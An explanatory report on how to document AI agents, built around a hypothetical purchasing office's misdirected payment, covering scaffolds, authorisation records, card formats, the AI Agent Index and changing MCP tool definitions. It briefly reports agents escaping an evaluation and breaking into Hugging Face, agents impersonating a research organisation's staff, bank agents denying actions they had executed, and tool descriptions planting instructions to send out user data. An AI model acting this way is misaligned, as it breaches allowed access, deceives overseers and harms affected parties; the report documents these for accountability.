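# Documenting AI agents: records of capabilities, tools and interactions between agents

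## What an agent consists of and which records describe it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which takes in text and produces text. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent asked to pay this month's invoices may open a mailbox, look up a supplier in a database and send a bank transfer, with the result of each step affecting the next. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), finds no consensus on a definition and instead lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps towards a user's goal.

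Documenting an agent means keeping records that let a reviewer work out later what the agent could do, what it was allowed to do, and what it did. The reviewer may be an internal auditor, an incident investigator, an outside evaluator or a regulator, and usually neither built the agent nor watched it act.

A hypothetical purchasing office uses three agents. An invoice agent reads suppliers' emails. A coordinator, meaning an agent or program that divides a task among other agents and combines their results, passes the details to a payment agent, which may transfer up to 5,000 euros without approval. An email announces a changed bank account, and the payment agent transfers 4,800 euros to the wrong account. The explanation has to come from the agents' other parts and the interactions between the agents, because knowing which language model all three use explains almost nothing about this payment.

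### The parts of an agent

A model takes in a prompt and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move money on its own. The system prompt is the developer's standing instruction, included every time the agent is used, that sets out the agent's role and rules. The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, is the code around the model that builds its prompts, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, add that a scaffold may check whether a tool is safe to use.

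In one step of the invoice agent, the scaffold might join the system prompt, the task and the text of a new email into a single prompt. The model then writes a reasoning trace (the text it produces while working towards an action) and a request to look up the supplier. The scaffold checks the form of the request, carries it out and puts the result into the next prompt. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the scaffold reaches its step limit. The whole execution, from the instruction to the end, is called a run. The model receives only what the scaffold passes to it, which often causes problems. Ezell and colleagues mention a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because some error messages never reach the model.

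A tool is anything the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a search service or a payment system. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections.

Memory is the information an agent stores and reads back. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added statements on agents to the government's AI technical standard in June 2026. The agency distinguishes state, which an agent keeps during one task and then clears, from short-term memory, which lasts for a session, and long-term memory, which stays in a database across sessions. An agent with long-term memory can behave differently from one session to the next even if its code hasn't changed.

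Permissions determine which tools the agent may use and what it may do with them. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and its rights over them, such as whether it can only read a supplier database or also write to it. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to proceed, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The payment agent has a small action-space and, below 5,000 euros, considerable autonomy. A limit like this can be an instruction in the system prompt, which a model may fail to follow, or a check in code that blocks transfers above the limit. IMDA advises organisations to prefer hard limits, such as the check in code.

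Finally, an agent may work with other agents. They may work one after another, under a supervising agent that calls specialists as if they were tools, or side by side, handing over work as needed. Some exchange tasks through the open protocol Agent2Agent (A2A). An agent's configuration is the exact combination of model version, system prompt, scaffold, tools, permissions and settings at a given time.

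### One model, different agents

Changing one sentence of a system's configuration can change its behaviour. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, traced this to a change to the system prompt, as Ezell and colleagues recount.

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested scaffolds experimentally by building a simulated retail bank with a forty-section rulebook and thirteen tools that make changes, such as refunding a fee or executing a transfer. Four open-weight models each worked through 156 cases under five scaffolds. In the first, the model made a single structured decision. In the second, it called tools step by step with the rulebook in its prompt. The other three varied this loop by making the model search for the rules, giving it a long customer history, or having a second copy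 of the model review every action.

The model qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly with the reviewer, the highest of the four models, and 82.1% when it had to search for the rules, the lowest of the four. The scaffold made no detectable difference for deepseek-v4.1-flash. The test for whether the effect varies between models fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07), so Huyut treats the variation as suggestive.

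Results from programming tasks suggest that the scaffold matters less to success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Because each run either passes or fails, 0.3% of the variance means that success rates differed between scaffolds by a standard deviation of less than three percentage points. The scaffold did affect token use. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

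*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a larger gap. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of an earlier version of the same benchmark under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, the scaffold of its developer, Anthropic. Part of such a gap may come from how the scaffold is connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a scaffold whose score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when a full adapter replaced a minimal one. In the paper's own runs, no scaffold was consistently ahead. Effects appeared only in particular pairings of scaffold and model, and their direction changed with the model.

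Agents with similar success rates can also behave differently. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which examines how tool-using agents fail, two scaffolds around the same Qwen model produced different outcomes on 134 of 570 cases. The model succeeded on 75 of these only under one scaffold and on 59 only under the other, so the overall success rates differed by less than three percentage points. Some of this disagreement would presumably also appear between two batches of runs of the same agent.

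The average effect of a scaffold looks modest, but for some pairings of scaffold and model it is large. The model's name does not show which case applies, which is reason enough to record the whole configuration. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

### What earlier documentation leaves out

Structured documentation of AI systems is older than today's agents. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet describes a dataset's purpose, contents, collection process and suitable uses. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed a one- to two-page record of a trained model's intended uses and performance, including how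 performance differs between groups of people. According to Ferreira (2026) in *Knowledge Cards*, IBM's AI FactSheets and AI companies' system cards then extended the practice to trustworthiness and the risks of deployed systems. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) groups all four types of document together and finds that they usually serve developers' needs more than governance.

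None of these documents fully describes the purchasing office's agent. A datasheet covers what went into the model but not the agent's actions. A model card describes one part of the agent, often before anyone has decided which tools to attach. A factsheet adds evidence on trustworthiness, but it describes an AI system in general and does not include one office's payment limit. System cards come closest because they cover a deployed system as a whole, but the companies that release the system normally write them and cannot know what a customer will later connect to it.

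Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) catalogued 67 agentic systems in *The AI Agent Index*. They found no equivalent framework for documenting agents, so they designed their own. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) asked for agent cards, which are short structured descriptions of an agent. These cards list the tools the agent interacts with, its level of autonomy and evidence that it can reach only the data and tools it needs (least privilege).

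Others see a wider gap in the older formats. *Policy Cards* (2025) argues that they describe a system without setting out the rules it must obey, and Ferreira argues that they leave out the knowledge a system reasons from. Both works propose a new card to fill the gap they identify, which is a reason for some caution about their claims. The claim that the older formats omit tools and permissions is easier to accept, because it follows from what an agent consists of.

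### Descriptions and logs

Datasheets, model cards and agent cards are descriptions, written before a run, of what the agent is and what it may do. A log records what the agent did during a run. In the purchasing office, a description states that the payment agent may transfer up to 5,000 euros without approval. A log shows a call to the payment system at a certain minute, with an account number and the amount of 4,800 euros. A reviewer needs the log to see that the transfer took place and the description to check whether the agent was allowed to make it.

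Ezell and colleagues define the activity log as a record of the inputs and outputs of the agent and each of its components, along with details such as timestamps and identifiers. The transcript is the part of the log that shows, in order, what the model read and wrote and which tools it called. The outcome is separate from both records. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

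The agent's final message is the weakest evidence of what it did. In Huyut's bank, the agent broke a rule in 287 episodes, and in 26% of those its message to the customer denied the action it had just executed. The exact share is uncertain because the customer's scripted follow-up may have prompted some of the denials, and because two language models did the labelling, with a human check on a sample. Still, someone who read only the conversation would have counted these episodes as correct refusals.

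Most descriptions of an agent are written during its design and development. At the design stage, the Digital Transformation Agency requires Australian government agencies to define each agent's role, goals and access rights, and advises them to list the tools each agent needs and map its decision points. During development, developers add the system prompt, the scaffold code and a log of changes to both.

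Evaluation produces both kinds of record. Each trial is a run and leaves a log, while the summary of many trials becomes part of the description. The Digital Transformation Agency wants tests to check, among other things, whether an agent picks the right tool, passes accurate parameters and retrieves the right information from memory. Readers can learn little from a success rate about why an agent failed, so the logs of individual trials are worth keeping with the summary. Early use then produces the same kind of log under real conditions.

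### Who holds which record

These records are rarely kept in one place. The developer builds the agent, the deployer puts it to use and the tool provider runs a tool it calls. There is often also a model vendor, which hosts the model and charges for each call. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), such a vendor can see the input and output of every model call, along with its time, session and account, but not the agent's tools or its actions in the outside world.

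| Party | Usually holds | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Text, time, session and account of each model call | Tools, scaffold code, effects of actions |
| Developer | System prompt, scaffold code, change log, evaluation results | Accounts and permissions the deployer adds later |
| Deployer | Permissions, approvals, activity logs of agents it runs itself | Inner workings of agents it has bought |
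| Tool provider | Requests received, changes made, errors | The prompt and reasoning behind a request |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. If the purchasing office built its own agents, it is both developer and deployer and has most of the material, but if it bought them, it may have little more than a user manual and its own bank statements. IMDA therefore advises deployers to ask outside suppliers for features such as logs of tool calls and access history, and to narrow the agent's task or choose another supplier if these are not available. Individual users can also hold some of the material, such as the settings of an account to which they gave the agent access.

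*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor in the supply chain has a complete picture of how the whole system works. In one example from 2026, an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct the agent's actions. OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in its evaluation. According to Chocron and colleagues, the source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations connected.

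### What a reviewer would ask

The wrong payment is a much smaller affair, but a reviewer would still need records from several parties. The questions would include these:

- Which model version, system prompt, scaffold and tools made up each of the three agents on the day of the payment?
- Who set the limit of 5,000 euros, and did it sit in code or only in a prompt?
- Was the payment agent allowed to pay an account that the office had never used before?
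- Did anyone test the agents with a changed bank account before the office began to use them?
- What exactly did the email contain, and how much of it reached the model in the invoice agent?
- Did the coordinator pass on the fact that the account was new, or only a number and an amount?
- Could the payment agent look up the supplier's earlier bank details, and did it?
- Is the account that received the money the one in the email?
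- Did any agent store the new account in memory, so that next month's payment would go there too?
- Does the bank's record of the transfer match the payment agent's log and its final message?
- Has anyone changed the agents since?

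## Recording what an agent can do and what it may do

Records of agents often don't distinguish between what the agent can do, what someone has authorised it to do, and what people have seen it do. A line such as "pays supplier invoices up to 5,000 euros" could mean any of the three. The bank might reject larger transfers, the finance manager might have forbidden them, or the agent might never have tried one.

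An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a risk framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. It defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out autonomously with the tools and resources it can access.

A person decides what an agent may do. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide written with the consultancy Capgemini, defines authority as an agent's permissions to read, write, communicate or transact, including any right to make binding commitments for the organisation. According to the guide, organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what they should authorise it to do.

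Tests, logs and incidents show what an agent has done, which can include behaviour that no description would list. In October 2026, for example, agents in an outside evaluation probed a research organisation's website and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

Suppose the purchasing office's payment agent reaches the bank through the finance manager's login. It can then pay any account in Europe, including ones the office has never paid. Nobody decided whether it may pay new accounts, because the only written rule was a limit of 5,000 euros. In every test, the agent paid known suppliers at their usual accounts. Anyone who had compared these three facts would have noticed, before the email arrived, that the agent could pay new accounts although nobody had authorized or tested such payments.

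### Purpose, exclusions and action space

*AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading the maturity of agents, sets a sensible standard for the purpose field. A newcomer should be able to tell from the documentation what the agent does, who it is for, what it takes in and what it produces. The next criterion is looser, because documentation passes if it lists either forbidden uses or known limitations. A record needs both, because limitations are findings about what the agent can do, and an office may decide to forbid a use that the agent handles well. For example, the office could forbid the payment agent from paying wages even if it is good at paying them.

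Exclusions matter most when people find new uses for an agent that already works. The World Economic Forum asks organisations to record which conditions would put a deployment outside its intended use, so that its scope cannot grow without approval.

Khoo and colleagues prefer to describe an agent's action space by listing actions rather than tools. Tools often overlap, as competing web search services do, and a single tool can allow several actions. For example, one connection to the code-hosting service GitHub lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit code. Khoo and colleagues add that laypeople find risks easier to understand when they are described as actions, which helps if the record has to be signed by someone like the head of a purchasing office.

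One of the thirteen capabilities on their own list, "business transactions", again defines what an agent can do partly by what it may do, because it covers payments and reservations "within authorized limits". An agent able to exceed its limit would not quite fit the entry, although a reviewer would worry about that agent most.

The record should also list the rights the agent has in practice. GovTech's *What is a Baseline?*, a companion page to the framework, warns that agents may inherit too many privileges from shared accounts. A health-care professional interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* described a similar problem, in which an employee with access to patient data builds and shares an agent, and a colleague without that access can then reach the data through it. In the purchasing office, the finance manager's login may let the payment agent set up standing orders as well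 as single transfers. A record that lists only transfers would describe what the office intended but omit standing orders from the agent's action space.

### Autonomy levels

Many records give autonomy as a single number, which means little unless the record also names the scale. Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, traces them back to ten levels of automation for operating equipment remotely under the sea. For agents it adopts the scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base on the user's role:

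- **L1, operator:** the user directs all the agent's actions.
- **L2, collaborator:** the user and the agent plan and act together.
- **L3, consultant:** the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- **L4, approver:** the agent involves the user only in specified risky situations.
- **L5, observer:** the user can only monitor.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step or let a less capable one run unattended.

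Other scales use the same numbers and words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several. At level 3 of one scale, the AI collaborates with a person as an equal, while at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent leads and the user is the consultant. The first scale also uses the word "consultant", at level 2, but for the AI.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale based on what an agent may do without a person. At A2, the agent carries out consequential actions only after human approval or an equivalent confirmation. At A3, it carries them out alone within set bounds, and at A4 it may also delegate bounded authority to other agents. The payment agent is at A3 for a transfer of 4,800 euros and at A2 for one of 6,000 euros, but on Feng and colleagues' scale it is at L4 for both. It therefore makes more sense to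 record a level for each kind of action, with the name of the scale, than one number for the whole agent.

### Approvals, limits, people and dates

The World Economic Forum recommends recording approval points in a register of consequential events, meaning outputs with a significant legal, financial, security or similar impact. Each entry records why the event matters, whether it can be reversed, what the checkpoint is, who the approver is and how to escalate the event. A checkpoint can be a person or an automatic rule in code. The record should also state how long an approval lasts, since approving one transfer to a new account is different from approving every later transfer to it.

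An approver's name is weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed the request. The guide warns that reviewers tire, defer to the agent's recommendations and may face more requests than they can examine.

A spending limit needs a period as well as an amount. With a limit of 5,000 euros per transfer and no daily total, the payment agent could make twenty transfers of 4,800 euros in a morning and move 96,000 euros without asking anyone. The guide's suggestions, such as spend caps and cost-per-task thresholds, mainly concern the cost of running an agent. The record needs a separate entry for the money an agent may move, which should also state whether the limit is set in code or in a prompt.

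The record should list known failures with the configuration that produced them, and it can summarize test results. "Not tested" is a useful entry because a reader may assume a blank field means the agent has no failures.

The accountable person should have the power to stop the agent. Practitioners in the explainability study worried about agents that keep setting themselves tasks with no clear owner to switch them off. The World Economic Forum divides the job among a deployment owner, a risk owner who approves the delegation, and an operations owner who supervises the agent and intervenes. In a small office, one person may fill all three roles, so nobody independent has checked the delegation.

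Finally, the record needs a date and the agent's exact configuration. If a developer replaces the model, the earlier findings about capability and behaviour may no longer hold, but the authorisation stays in force until someone withdraws it, so the new agent acts on permission given to the old one. The guide tries to prevent this by requiring a fresh authorisation after incidents and after changes to scope, tools or authority.

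The office's record for the payment agent, as it might have stood before the wrong payment, could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay supplier invoices passed on by the coordinator | May do |
| Excluded uses | Wages, refunds, loans | May do |
| Action space | Transfers to any account in Europe; standing orders, through the finance manager's login | Can do |
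| Autonomy level | A3 up to 5,000 euros, A2 above | May do |
| Approval points | Finance manager approves each transfer above 5,000 euros; no rule for new accounts | May do |
| Limits | 5,000 euros per transfer without approval, checked in the scaffold's code; no daily total | May do |
| Known failures | Paid one duplicate invoice in testing; changed bank details not tested | Seen to do |
| Accountable person | Finance manager | Responsibility |
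| Date and configuration | 1 September 2026, configuration 12 | Applies to all entries |

A reviewer can establish from this record that the amount was within the limit. It is less clear whether the office had authorised the payment. The agent was meant to pay suppliers, and the money went to somebody else, but the office had given it no rule for telling suppliers from other payees. The "no rule" and "not tested" entries give a reviewer reason to examine the office's decisions as well as the agent. They cannot show whether the check in the code worked when the payment was made.

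### How the proposed formats differ

The agent cards that practitioners asked for in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* are strongest on capability. The study, by two researchers at the governance-software company Credo AI, combined ten interviews with a survey of 370 executives. The cards would list an agent's owner, developer, inputs, outputs, direct abilities, expected behaviours, risk assessment, tools, autonomy level and evidence of least privilege. Executives would use them to see who owns an agent and its overall risk, while security staff would use the detail to limit what a compromised agent could reach. The A2A Agent Card has a different purpose, and *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that even a correctly signed one may contain false claims about capability.

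Credo AI's researchers want governance software to generate the cards automatically from the platforms agents run on. This would keep the list of permissions current, but software can only collect the permissions an agent has, not determine which ones somebody meant to grant. An automatically generated list is most useful when someone compares it with a written authorisation and records any differences. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists this gap between intended policy and actual practice as something researchers could still document.

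*Policy Cards* gives the most exact format for recording what an agent may do. Each card is a structured file with ten required sections, including ones on scope, controls, monitoring and change management. A rule in the controls section has five parts: who acts, the action, the object, the condition and the effect. The effect must be to allow the action, deny it or require escalation to a person. Exceptions need an approver, a justification and an expiry period.

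One rule for the purchasing office would allow the payment agent to transfer up to 5,000 euros to a supplier. Another would require escalation if the office has never paid the account before. The transfer of 4,800 euros meets both conditions, so the office would also have to specify that escalation takes priority. If it had done so, and if software had checked the account against past payments, the transfer would have been held until a person looked at it.

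The format comes with a validator that checks, for instance, that a card does not expire before it takes effect. A valid card can still contain a foolish rule or omit a necessary one. How well a card constrains an agent also depends on whether software enforces the card by intercepting tool calls or the agent only reads it in its prompt.

The World Economic Forum's format, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), is broader and written mainly for people. Its seven sections cover:

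- identity and scope
- operating context
- authority and consequential events
- controls
- evaluation evidence
- monitoring, incidents and changes
- sign-offs

The three levels of authority are permitted, conditional and prohibited. An organisation fills in the sections of the record as it designs, tests and then runs the agent. The sections due at each stage need approval before the next stage begins.

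An ACAP covers a whole deployment, so the purchasing office would write one for all three agents, with details for each. It also includes a rule that an agent called by another may do only what both are authorised to do. The coordinator would therefore need authority over payments itself before it could ask the payment agent to make one. The office could easily miss this if it wrote three separate records.

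The guide claims that no existing agent documentation helps track levels of authority for a specific use case, but it overlooks *Policy Cards*, which appeared seven months earlier and set rules for a specific deployment. The World Economic Forum developed ACAP from working-group meetings, workshops and interviews, and calls it an early contribution towards a standard, so its benefits are still only expected.

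*AGENT-O* (Li and Tao, 2026) proposes an agent card for health care built on an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations that software can query. The card covers intended users, patient populations, excluded uses, human review and overrides. It also separates a model's role in the agent, the model's specification and the deployment used in a particular run. For example, a hospital could record that a model summarises patient notes, which version it is, and which provider and settings the hospital used on a given day.

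| Format | What the agent can do | What it may do | What people have seen it do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent card in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* | Abilities, tools, inputs and outputs | Autonomy level, evidence of least privilege | Performance figures from linked evaluations |
| *Policy Cards* | Links to other documents | Rules, exceptions, obligations | Events to log and thresholds to check |
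| ACAP, from the World Economic Forum | Technical description, often from an agent card | Graded actions, approvers, limits | Evaluation evidence, incidents, changes |
| AGENT-O, from Li and Tao | Models, tools, workflow | Clinical uses, exclusions, human review | Evaluations, failures, runs |
| Framework of Khoo and colleagues | Thirteen capabilities | Roles and access controls | Risks drawn from real cases and studies |

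Of the five, ACAP comes closest to a complete record, and a Policy Card is the easiest for software to enforce. The GovTech framework is mainly a method for finding risks, so its list of capabilities is most useful as vocabulary for one of the others. A small office could keep a one-page table and turn the two or three most important rules into code.

Li and Tao also measured how much of this information researchers already report. They had GPT-5.1 score 279 papers on health-related agents. Among papers to which each category applied, reporting was incomplete in 84.6% for runtime and architecture, 82.8% for governance and safety, and 25.8% for evaluation. Incomplete reporting was usually partial, and only 55 papers had nothing on governance and safety. The scores measure what the papers report, not how safe the agents are, and no panel of human reviewers checked GPT-5.1's labels.

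### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the index of 67 systems, provides the best evidence on what developers publish about commercial agents. It records 45 fields of information about each of 30 widely used or otherwise prominent agents, using only public sources and corrections from the developers. The cutoff was 31 December 2025. Seven of the researchers filled in the fields, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. The developers had four weeks to correct the drafts, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

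Of the 1,350 entries, 227 were empty. Most of the gaps were in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and impact, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) had no public information, compared with about 8% of entries in the other fields. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents. There were published capability benchmark results for nine agents.

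Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This count may be too high, because elsewhere in the paper Staufer and colleagues credit only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with a dedicated card. Their entry for Claude Code refers to the system card for a model, Opus 4.5, which has a section on agentic misuse. Yet Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, so a filled field doesn't necessarily mean that anyone evaluated the agent as a whole.

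The Index also shows why a product may need more than one autonomy level. Claude Code ranges from L1 to L4 depending on its settings. HubSpot's Breeze Agents are at L1 to L3 while a customer designs them and at L5 once events trigger them automatically. They require approval by default but can run without it when triggered automatically. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents in the Index, but four agents that act autonomously had no documented way to do so.

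The Index shows how little a customer or regulator could learn from public documents at the end of 2025. An empty field does not prove that a developer has no internal record, since a company may have run hundreds of tests and published none of them. The researchers marked a field "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. They searched mainly in English and Mandarin, and they acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations. They also did not test the agents, so a filled field may repeat a developer's statement that nobody outside the company has checked.

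*The 2025 AI Agent Index* appears to be the latest edition of the index that Casper and colleagues began. It came out in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability, and the index's website still presented it as current in June 2026. Developers have released many agents since its cutoff, so its figures are a baseline and may not describe the market at the end of 2026.

### Public and internal versions

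The case for publishing this information is that a company buying an agent can't decide well what to authorise without knowing what the developer tested. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy, of which only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes developers as sharing plenty about what agents can do while withholding evidence of safety practices.

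However, details about an agent's weaknesses can help attackers. Staufer and colleagues accept that even their index could guide someone towards vulnerable systems, but defend it by pointing out that they used only information that was already public. The payment agent's record is more sensitive. A fraudster who knew about the 5,000-euro limit would ask for 4,800 euros, and one who knew the approver's name could impersonate her. Developers may also want to keep system prompts and test methods from competitors.

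Secrecy protects some parts of an agent's record better than others. It does little for a spending limit, which a fraudster can discover by sending a few invoices, so the office needs controls that work even when outsiders know about them. Secrecy is more useful for an unfixed failure, because publishing it before the repair gives attackers a method and gives most customers nothing they can act on. A general statement of the agent's purpose, exclusions and human approval requirements reveals very little to an attacker.

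It therefore seems reasonable to keep one full internal record and a shorter public version drawn from it. For the payment agent, the public version could give its purpose, the excluded uses, the requirement that a person approve larger transfers, a contact for reporting errors, and the date. The exact limit, the login, the approver's name and the untested cases would stay in the internal version, which auditors and investigators could see. Both versions should carry the same configuration number so that readers can check that they describe the same agent.

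The public version risks becoming advertising. HubSpot reports that an outside firm carried out penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, but publishes neither the method nor the results, so a customer can't tell what the test covered or whether the agent passed. Marking each missing entry in the public version as "withheld", "not tested" or "does not exist" can reduce this problem. These labels reveal little to an attacker, and a customer can use them to decide which questions to ask before signing a contract.

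## Recording tools, data and memory

The payment agent's record summarizes its action space in one line. Whoever writes that line has to compile it from the agent's tools, and a reviewer who doubts it needs the details of those tools. The reviewer also needs to know what the agent read and what it remembered, in order to trace where the account number in the wrong payment came from.

### What an MCP tool definition contains

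An agent that uses MCP learns about its tools from a server, the program that offers them. The scaffold requests a list and receives one definition for each tool. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, a definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types. It can also include a schema for the results and annotations about the tool's behaviour. The agent's side must treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a server it trusts.

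A simplified definition of the payment agent's transfer tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "make_transfer",
  "description": "Pay a supplier from the office's main account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "account": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["account", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The tool's description mentions only suppliers, but its schema accepts any text as an account. If the agent's record included only the description, it would omit that the tool can also pay accounts that don't belong to suppliers.

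A tool definition has no field for a version number, and two servers may have the same name, so the record needs the server's address or software package, and its release. The list of tools can also vary with the caller's credentials. For example, a finance manager might see a tool for standing orders that a clerk would not. The record should therefore state whose credentials produced the list, and when.

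### The description as an input

The scaffold puts tool definitions into the model's prompt, so a description can change what the agent does. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a description as both a specification of the tool and an instruction to the model. In the paper's illustrative example, the description of a share-price tool mentions a start and an end but doesn't name the arguments or the date format. The model can't work out how to request a single month, so it requests several years of prices.

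Hasan and colleagues also had language models fill in missing parts of descriptions and then ran agents on a benchmark. The median success rate rose by 5.85 percentage points, but the number of steps rose by 67%, and performance got worse in about one in six cases. A provider that improves its descriptions may therefore make some agents slower or less reliable.

Descriptions also affect which tool a model chooses. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote different descriptions for servers with identical code and gave the model gpt-4o-mini 1,000 requests. The model selected servers 17.8% of the time when their descriptions made their function clear and 6.2% when they did not. The test used only one small, older model, but *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, by Faghih, Wang and colleagues, likewise found that some edits to a description drastically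 increase a tool's use.

An attacker can use a tool's description to give an agent instructions. Ezell and colleagues mention harmless-looking tools whose descriptions tell the agent to send a user's data to someone else. The record should include the full text that the model received, since a summary of the tool's purpose would probably omit such an instruction.

### How reliable the descriptions are

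Hasan and colleagues examined the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of them and an unclear purpose in 56%. A language model graded the descriptions against a rubric so strict that almost all of them failed. The 97.1% figure therefore doesn't help much in telling good tools from bad ones.

It matters more to a reviewer whether a tool's description matches its code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 descriptions from 2,214 servers with the code behind them and found a mismatch in 9.93%. The most common problem was a description that overstated what the tool could do. Other descriptions left out side effects. In one illustration, a tool for checking the weather also saves the city in the user's history, updates a profile and sends the query to an analytics service.

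Shi and colleagues also relied on a language model. They asked it once whether each pair was consistent and once whether it was inconsistent, then used a further prompt when the answers disagreed. The exact percentage is uncertain, but a rate anywhere near one in ten is high enough that an inventory should separate the provider's claims about a tool from what someone has confirmed by testing it or reading its code.

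### Versions and hashes

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a text. With a standard method such as SHA-256, the same text always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a different one. To record a tool definition, the office would fetch it, put it into a fixed format, compute its hash and store the hash with the full text, the date and the server's release. Repeating the procedure later and comparing the hashes shows whether the definition has changed.

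Suppose the provider of the transfer tool adds a sentence to the description: "If an email gives a newer account, use that one." The tool's name and arguments stay the same, and every old call still works. The new hash differs from the stored one, and the reviewer can find the added sentence by comparing the two texts. With only the stored hash, the reviewer would know that something had changed but not what.

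The fixed format matters because a change in spacing alone changes the hash. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a database that removed surplus spaces before computing its hashes. A later check hashed the raw text and so wrongly reported 34 of 781 descriptions as out of date. The record should therefore include the exact procedure or, preferably, the program that carries it out.

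Separate hashes for a tool's description and schema help show which has changed. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studied 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers. If users had to approve a tool again after any change to its definition, these releases would have triggered 2,004 requests, compared with 1,197 if only changes to the input schema counted.

Many schema changes are harmless, but some give an agent new powers while keeping old calls valid. For example, a release of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on a computer, added an argument for choosing the shell, the program that interprets the commands. A rule written for one shell then no longer determined what the agent could run. Ameur and colleagues found 580 schema changes that kept all old calls valid, 412 of which let the tool accept new input. At least 76 added or widened an argument that affects, for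 example, where data goes or how a command runs. These were concentrated in a few servers, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

The software that connects agents to tools rarely catches such changes. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients and scanners and could determine how six of them behave. None of the six prompted the user to approve a tool again when its schema widened. An office that wants to detect these changes has to keep its own copies of tool schemas and compare them.

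### How often tools change

Estimates vary widely because researchers have measured different things. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured changes to the tools most directly in *MCPEvol-Bench*. They collected 9,273 versions of 515 servers and compared each server's first version with its latest. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed 22.1%. The servers averaged 18 versions each, so the sample probably leans towards projects that change often.

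Two other studies follow the public MCP registry, a directory of servers. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) took a snapshot of all 21,643 entries in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% (about 21% of the whole registry) had changed their description, software packages or network address. Kraishan classes 40.6% of the 8,900 as changing silently, which means their identifiers stayed the same while their meaning or destination changed. Many of these servers had only rewritten their descriptions, but 370 had moved their address to a different host. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, although a takeover would look the same in the registry.

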